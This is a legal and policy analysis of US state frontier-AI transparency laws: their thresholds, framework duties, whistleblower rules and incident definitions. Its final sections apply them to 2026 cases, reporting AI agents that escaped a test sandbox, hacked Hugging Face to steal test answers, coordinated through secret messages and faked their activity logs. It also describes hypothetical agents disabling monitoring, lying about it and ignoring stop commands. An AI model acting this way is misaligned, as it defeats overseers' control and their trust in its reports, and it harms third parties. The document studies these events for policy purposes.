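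The rule is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute seems to count the computing power used for the original training as well. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Qwen.

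The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading. It depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used very little. This is probably the better reading, but Curl also notes that it could let the makers of applications such as Cursor, a coding tool, fine-tune an open model close to the frontier without being covered. Curl proposes counting all the computing power used to make a model but covering only companies with a substantial business in AI development.

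Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computation. SB 53 doesn't mention the computation used to train the teacher. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original bill defined frontier models to include a model distilled from another frontier model if the new model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act has no such clause.

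### Five hard cases

The table applies California's definitions to five invented cases.

| Case | Frontier model? | Large frontier developer? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup's capable model, trained cheaply with 3.3 × 10^24 operations | No | No | None |
| A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations | No | No | None until it starts a run meant to pass 10^26 |
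| A laboratory with $5 billion from investors, $20 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Short report on release; incident reports |
| A foreign developer with $1 billion in revenue and an open-weight model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | All, but hard to enforce |
| A large developer's model at 2 × 10^26 that it never releases | Yes | Yes | Framework, confidential risk summaries and incident reports; no public report on the model |

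The most serious problem with the threshold is that it can miss capable models trained with less compute. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though others would probably do so soon. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American ones. California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

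The rich company just under the threshold is less worrying. It could stop training early to avoid the law, but it would be giving up capability it needs to compete just to save some paperwork.

A revenue test has a real flaw, which is that it can miss a well-funded laboratory because investment is not revenue. Such a laboratory could spend billions on training and use the resulting model internally for years without being required to produce a safety framework. New York's original test would have covered it, since it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum noted at the time that California's revenue test could cover a different group of companies. Spending is a better measure of how advanced a laboratory's work is, but revenue is easier for the state to check.

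SB 53 does not distinguish between foreign and American developers, and it counts publishing a model's weights as deploying it. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but a model that New Yorkers download would probably qualify. Collecting a fine from a foreign developer with no American staff or assets would be difficult. The developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but the statute doesn't say whether these include a copy that someone else has heavily modified, so it is unclear when the developer's responsibility ends.

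The law covers models used only inside the company because its definitions depend on training rather than release. A developer can give outsiders access to a model mainly for development or evaluation without publishing a report, because this does not count as deployment. New York fully exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

### Updating the thresholds

California's legislators expected their thresholds to become outdated. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend each year whether to change the three definitions that determine whom and what the law covers. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. Under the statute, the definition of a large frontier developer should apply to "well-resourced" developers, so the department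 has good grounds to propose a test that counts money raised from investors.

The department must favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict with accuracy. A developer can predict how much computation it will use before training starts, but outsiders often can't check the total. Testing what the model can do would reflect the actual danger more closely, but the results arrive only after training, when the company may already have needed a framework.

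The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but lets the regulator consider other measures, such as test results and the number of users. A scientific panel can also flag a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This flexibility would deal with capable models trained with little compute better than a fixed number, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate and narrow, but accepts that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

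### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

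- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a published recipe for a toxin therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the act, but a model that combines scattered papers into a working protocol might, if no other source sets out the whole procedure. A company can't claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

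The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. If an AI agent's attack destroyed $100 million of a company's data and cut its market value by $3 billion, only the $100 million would count, well short of the $1 billion threshold.

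### How hazard-neutral the laws are

These laws impose the same duties whatever the hazard, as the argument from shared risk factors would suggest. But companies must assess only catastrophic risk as the states define it, so a company could comply fully without mentioning job losses, mass persuasion or medical errors.

Even some sudden disasters fall outside the definition. If a terrorist group used a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and killed 60 people, that would fit, even though people directed every step. If a criminal gang used the same model to write malware, ran the attack itself and shut down a hospital, and 60 patients died, that probably would not fit. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the text doesn't require the humans to be well-meaning. An attacker reported in 2025 automated 80–90% of an intrusion, but the human supervision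 in the remainder might have been enough to keep it outside the cyberattack provision.

The definition also omits mistakes. If a model recommended the same wrong dose in 40 hospitals and two patients died in each, the 80 deaths would involve no weapon, crime or escape from control. A court might also treat them as 40 incidents instead of one.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justifies the list by marginal risk, reasoning that each item once required expert knowledge. A search engine can point someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information in them and guide that person through making a pathogen. With a short list, companies also know what to assess. If the law covered all serious social harm, nobody could determine when a company's share of the damage from rising unemployment had reached $1 billion.

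The states can also address other harms in separate laws. Curl notes that California enacted laws on companion chatbots and pornographic deepfakes in the same session as SB 53. That division makes sense if legislators directly regulate the harms they understand and use disclosure to learn about the rest.

But the same reasoning supports a wider definition. According to the committee's own analysis, deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job displacement have already had effects, while scientists still debate the risk of widespread harm from malicious users or loss of control. The committee also warns that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions, and that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures across healthcare or finance. Evidence about such gradual harms is scarce, and these laws will not make companies share some of the evidence that does exist, which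 is in their records of how people use their products.

The word "foreseeable" narrows the definition further, because a company has no duty to assess a risk that nobody could foresee. This limits one attraction of general disclosure duties, the chance of catching hazards nobody had thought of. The part of the definition on models that evade control helps somewhat, since it covers any way an uncontrolled model might cause mass harm. Compliance may also have wider benefits. For example, a company that secures its weights against theft because of the biological risk also makes them harder to steal for fraud.

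The laws therefore cover only a few kinds of sudden, large-scale harm, though they treat those kinds alike. They are broader than a rule for screening DNA orders, but much narrower than the argument from shared risk factors would support.

### Whether the thresholds protect incumbents

SB 53 seems designed to avoid favouring large companies, which critics often say regulation does because new competitors can't afford lawyers. Its findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A new company that trains a frontier model has to do little more than publish a web page with its contact details, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

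Business groups made the opposite complaint about SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size", since small companies can build dangerous models too. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who had cautioned that thresholds based on the developer can miss important small companies and catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. The law's computing threshold mostly avoids catching those large firms. The groups' main example of a missed company was DeepSeek, but its models fell below the computing threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought them under the law.

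The incumbents' conduct gives the charge some support. Anthropic backed SB 53 and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after its models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company seeking protection from competitors might do the same. But the heaviest duties fall on the incumbents, and Anthropic gave a plausible reason for accepting them. It said that without a common rule, competition could push every developer to cut back its safety disclosures.

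The charge is stronger against a lower threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, which Sacks said would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed that threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will exceed any fixed threshold, including the states' 10^26, but the revenue test in the state laws would still exempt them from the fullest duties.

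## Published safety frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report for each new model. They must also send a state agency, in confidence, regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### What a framework must cover

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

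- following national, international and industry standards
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- reducing the risks that those tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
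- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- organising the company so that staff carry all of this out
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a company could write that it uses outside assessors only when its own staff think a model is unusually risky.

New York requires somewhat more. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. A statement such as "We consult external experts where appropriate" might count as describing an approach, but it gives little detail. The state's new office can also issue rules on this requirement. If companies write one framework for all three states, New York's wording could lead to more detailed disclosure in the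 other two.

### Changing the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material" change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public learns of the change after the company has made it. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for judging the justification. Even so, a company can no longer legally drop an important promise without explanation, as Stelling and colleagues found some companies had done with their voluntary frameworks.

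The act's wording doesn't settle which framework a developer must follow during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a framework promises four weeks of outside testing. On March 1 the company's executives cut this to one week, on March 10 they release a model tested for one week, and on March 30 they publish the new framework. The company would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. The attorney general could answer that the only published framework on that day promised four weeks. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because the act requires a developer to publish and comply with the same document.

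### Reports on new models

A developer must provide a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework.

Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document they already tend to publish with a model. For example, OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, that it was treating the model as "High capability" in biology and cybersecurity, and that the model did not reach that level in AI self-improvement. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, below Critical.

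Developers have some control over when they owe a new report, because their own frameworks define how much a model must change to require one. A company that updates its models every few weeks could set a high threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bill also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare companies.

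Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Officials don't check the redactions before publication, but an investigator could later demand the full text, and from 2028 the auditors in Illinois will have access to it.

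### What Cal OES receives

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and informs the agency in writing. New York's act requires the state office to agree to the schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the secure portal for submitting these summaries.

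The duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that does little assessment will have little to send. The framework partly makes up for this, because the company must explain in it how it assesses risks from internal use, and must then do what it wrote.

These summaries may reach few people in government. They are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows the agency to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention the internal-use summaries there. The agency's yearly public report covers only incidents. A summary that described a worrying unreleased model could therefore stay with a few officials at an agency that has no power to fine anyone. Cal OES might be able to share it under more general powers, but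 New York's law is clearer, since the office there may send the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

The case for confidentiality is reasonable, since a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and companies may be franker in private. But legislators never see the summaries, so they can't use them to make better decisions.

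### Promises that become enforceable

If a large developer promises something in its framework, such as four weeks of outside testing, breaking that promise violates state law, even though no state law requires the company to make it.

False statements are a separate violation. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. There is no such exemption for breaking the framework itself, so a company that skipped a promised test by mistake would still have broken the law, though the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

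The table gives the maximum penalties for large developers. For Illinois, the figures for violations come from the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the daily penalty figure comes from METR.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can seek these penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
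| Operating without the required disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

New York's original act had much higher limits of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the definition starts at $500 million. The total could be much higher, because SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it available for 60 days, and a court counts each day as a violation, the maximum in California is $60 million instead of $1 million.

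### Whistleblowers

Outsiders who read a framework usually can't tell whether the company follows it, but employees often can. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting dangers, or from using contracts to stop them from reporting.

The special protection applies to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. This part of the act applies to all of the developer's foundation models, so a safety researcher can also report a danger from a model below the computing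 threshold.

If covered employees show that their reports probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Every quarter, the developer must share the reports with its directors and officers, except that directors and officers accused in a report don't see that report.

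One criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover few people. They exclude engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety incidents, and contractors hired to test models. METR points out that an older California law narrows this gap by protecting all employees in the state who report a violation of any statute to a government agency. Breaking a framework violates SB 53, so an engineer who told the attorney general that a developer had skipped a test its framework required would be protected.

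The older law wouldn't help an engineer who thought a model was dangerous if the company had fully followed its framework. The engineer would have no violation to report, and only covered employees can report a danger that involves no violation. This situation will be more common when frameworks are vaguer.

Illinois has a similar rule for covered employees. According to METR, the state also changed its general whistleblower law to protect anyone who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. The new provision doesn't limit who may receive the information, so it might protect an employee who goes to a journalist. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section.

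### The record since January 2026

By June 2026 all five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks. SB 53 was one reason, and another was Europe's code of practice, which had applied to most of these companies since August 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave company frameworks low scores before SB 53 took effect, so those scores are only a baseline for judging whether the law has improved the frameworks.

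Anthropic has a main safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance. Other companies could copy this arrangement to keep their boldest promises out of the document that a state can enforce. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents, so a company could not claim to follow a policy it had abandoned without legal risk.

Cal OES and the attorney general must each publish a first yearly report from January 1, 2027, on incidents and whistleblower reports respectively.

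### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be in place before such a model is released.

OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers, but The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, alleged that a second set was missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the missing safeguards as protections against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

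OpenAI replied that its framework requires the second set only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

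Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The last point is the most damaging for OpenAI. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, the company did nothing wrong by publishing it at release. If the report added a new condition, it changed the framework, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, which has something in common with both a contract and a rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to penalise someone for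 breaking an unclear rule.

A finding against OpenAI could discourage other companies from rating their models cautiously. OpenAI's system card says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. If a cautious rating exposes a company to fines for missing any safeguard the rating requires, other companies have a reason to wait for proof that a model has reached the threshold.

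### What the attorney general has done

In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It took no public action until after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. At the end of September, the office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into that incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

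Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in state court in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint's caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). SB 53 could still matter because a business practice that violates another statute can count as unfair competition in California.

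The choice of older laws makes sense because SB 53 provides for fines against developers but doesn't mention court orders to make them change how they work, which this suit seeks. The act also leaves existing remedies intact. However, one allegation is close to SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has not yet had the chance to defend itself in court against any of these allegations.

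Private groups can't seek penalties under SB 53, and some have turned to the same older law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out the case that four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### Testing one sentence from a framework

The July break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken a more dramatic promise in its Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" suited to that level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, calls the framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. But if OpenAI publishes this framework to satisfy SB 53, it is legally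 required to keep the promise.

A court would first have to decide whether a model had reached the Critical level. Nolan describes two ways for a model to qualify in cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on one well-defended target when given only a general goal. The July models exploited a previously unknown flaw and then broke into another company, with nobody directing them.

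One break-in is weak evidence that the models meet the first test, which requires "many" systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework, but he noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. The attack fits the second test better, though lawyers could argue over whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the method was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

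The attorney general would then need internal records to show that OpenAI had kept developing the model. Even that might not be enough, because the promise lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" its standards. On a literal reading, the company could resume work once it had written them down, even if it had built no safeguards. On that reading, a court could find the promise broken only if development continued after the model reached Critical and before OpenAI finished writing the standards.

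A commitment to a minimum evaluation period would be much easier to enforce. METR notes that the European code of practice recommends giving a model's evaluators at least 20 business days before release. If a company made that number a firm commitment in its framework, a court would only need to count the business days between the start of evaluation and the release.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

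Companies' two main legal objections to laws like these are that publication destroys trade secrets and that the First Amendment protects companies from having to speak. xAI has raised both in a lawsuit over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of that law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to William Simpson of the privacy association IAPP, the suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

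xAI lost the first round in 2026. The American Bazaar reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. This was a preliminary ruling about a different statute, so it is only modest encouragement for SB 53's defenders.

The trade-secrets objection is weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from anything they publish and don't have to describe their training data. The objection would be stronger if a state challenged a company's redactions and insisted that it publish the redacted material.

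Compelled speech is the harder question because a summary of catastrophic risk is largely a judgement, and courts most readily let a state require disclosure of plain facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise requires it to give opinions about danger.

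The state has a good reply, because SB 53 differs from the children's law. That law made companies judge which lawful speech might harm a child, and the court objected to enlisting them as censors. SB 53 is mostly about what a product can do, such as attack a network or help someone make a nerve agent. Developers also choose their own thresholds and wording, so the state doesn't make them express a disputed opinion. These differences should make SB 53 easier to defend, though fines for misleading statements about a risk that nobody can measure could still trouble a judge.

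Those fines might also make companies say less. A commenter on the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that the safest response to the ban on misleading statements is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The explainer's author replied that companies can't stay silent because the law requires them to publish risk summaries. The commenter answered that the law doesn't require executives to discuss the subject in podcasts or blog posts. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a candid executive, but a cautious lawyer may still advise saying nothing beyond the required documents.

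## What counts as a critical safety incident, tested on the 2026 agent break-ins

Frameworks and model reports contain a company's predictions about its own models. The duty to report critical safety incidents should alert officials when a prediction is wrong, so its value depends on which failures count as incidents.

### Four kinds of event

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts any of these as a critical safety incident:

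1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

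New York and Illinois use the same definition. A single injury is enough for the first and third categories. The second requires a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth can apply when no harm has occurred.

An earlier draft of the California bill covered more. The table compares the final law with the July 2025 version, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

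| Event | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

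The California Legislature's September floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the change as limiting some categories "to those that actually result in harm". New York's original act was also wider. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's wording.

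### What developers report, and to whom

A report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, say how long the problem went unnoticed, or describe what it will change.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
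| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that an incident has occurred, or on learning enough to reasonably believe so | On learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| First yearly summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as its length. Suppose engineers find on a Monday that an agent has falsified its records, and two weeks later the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. Under the act published by the Illinois General Assembly, the 72 hours probably run from that Monday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the lawyers finished, and so had 15 days from then. The text from the New York State Legislature includes both starting points, joined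 by "or", so a company there might also argue for the later one.

SB 53 requires few facts in an incident report and lets the developer amend it later. That weakens an objection the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised before the law passed, that a company might not have all the facts within 15 days.

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident puts anyone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

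All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws. Their yearly summaries contain only anonymised and aggregated information, which may be hard to produce when the laws cover so few companies. If Cal OES received one report in a year, a summary detailed enough to be useful would probably identify the company. Unlike California, New York and Illinois also require the summaries to recommend any changes the law needs.

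Members of the public can also report incidents through the same Cal OES portal. A company could therefore report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, even if the agent's developer did not. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### The European comparison

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU regulator for these models. The more urgent the event, the sooner the first report is due.

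| Event | First report due after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York and Illinois require some reports sooner than this, such as within 72 hours for a death from loss of control. The larger difference is in follow-up reporting. An American developer can meet its whole duty with a paragraph, while a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The signatory must also describe the chain of events and its response, and provide a root-cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed.

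But the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If thieves copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, a signatory to the code could argue that no serious incident had occurred and the five-day limit didn't apply. The AI Office would probably reject that argument, because it would defeat the purpose of the five-day limit for stolen weights. A developer that hadn't signed the code would have a stronger case, because only the Act's definition would bind it.

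### Testing the definition on short cases

If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, none of the three state laws requires a report, even though the thieves can now run the model without its safeguards. This is true even if the weights are worth $2 billion. Intangible property counts towards the $1 billion threshold, but the loss has to come from something the model does, and here people stole the weights. If someone uses the stolen copy six months later to make a poison that kills one person, the theft becomes reportable, but by then the developer may have no way to connect it to the death.

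The same gap weakens the emergency rule. If the thieves announced that they would use the model to attack a water supply in two days, the danger would be imminent, but the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident. The 24-hour duty therefore would not apply, though a sensible company would still call the police.

Suppose researchers design a test in which a model can secretly switch off its monitoring software. The model does so and then reports that the software is working. The developer doesn't have to report this, because the test was designed to elicit this behaviour. The exclusion is sensible, since otherwise a developer would have to file a report each time it looked for deception and found it. If the model did the same thing during ordinary coding work, the exclusion would not apply, but the developer would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially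 increased catastrophic risk.

A real case from April 2026 falls between these two. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also reached the wider internet. The researcher had meant to elicit only the breakout and the message. SB 53 excludes a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which suggests that the exclusion covers only what the researcher was testing for. Even without the exclusion, an escape is reportable under the fourth category only if it involved deception.

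In another invented case, an agent that controls hospital equipment ignores repeated commands to stop and switches off a ventilator, and a patient dies. This clearly fits the third category. If the agent is still running and other patients are at risk, the 24-hour rule applies as well. If a chatbot instead recommends a fatal dose and a nurse follows the advice, the patient also dies, but the developer probably doesn't have to report it, because nobody lost control of the model. The laws don't define loss of control, so a developer could also dispute whether it must report a case in which an agent caused serious harm but would have stopped if told to.

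The definition can also exclude very expensive events. If an agent acting alone caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack, injured nobody and did not deceive its developer, the attack would fit none of the four categories.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

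OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and placed the models in a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Without being told to, they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED.

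In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a report on the agents' behaviour after OpenAI gave both groups access to investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the report describes agents leaving secret messages for one another on a message board and faking parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

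### The fourth category, element by element

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied SB 53 to the breach soon after OpenAI's announcement. SB 53 was the only one of the three laws then in force. They ruled out the first three categories because nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. They found it uncertain whether each element of the fourth was met.

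The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, since the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July no public information showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

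The faked activity logs remove most of that doubt. OpenAI would rely on such logs to see what its agents had done, so falsifying them is a fairly clear way to subvert monitoring. If a lawyer for OpenAI argued that a model has no intention to deceive anyone, a court might not need to decide that question, because the law refers to deceptive "techniques", which the court could identify from what the model did.

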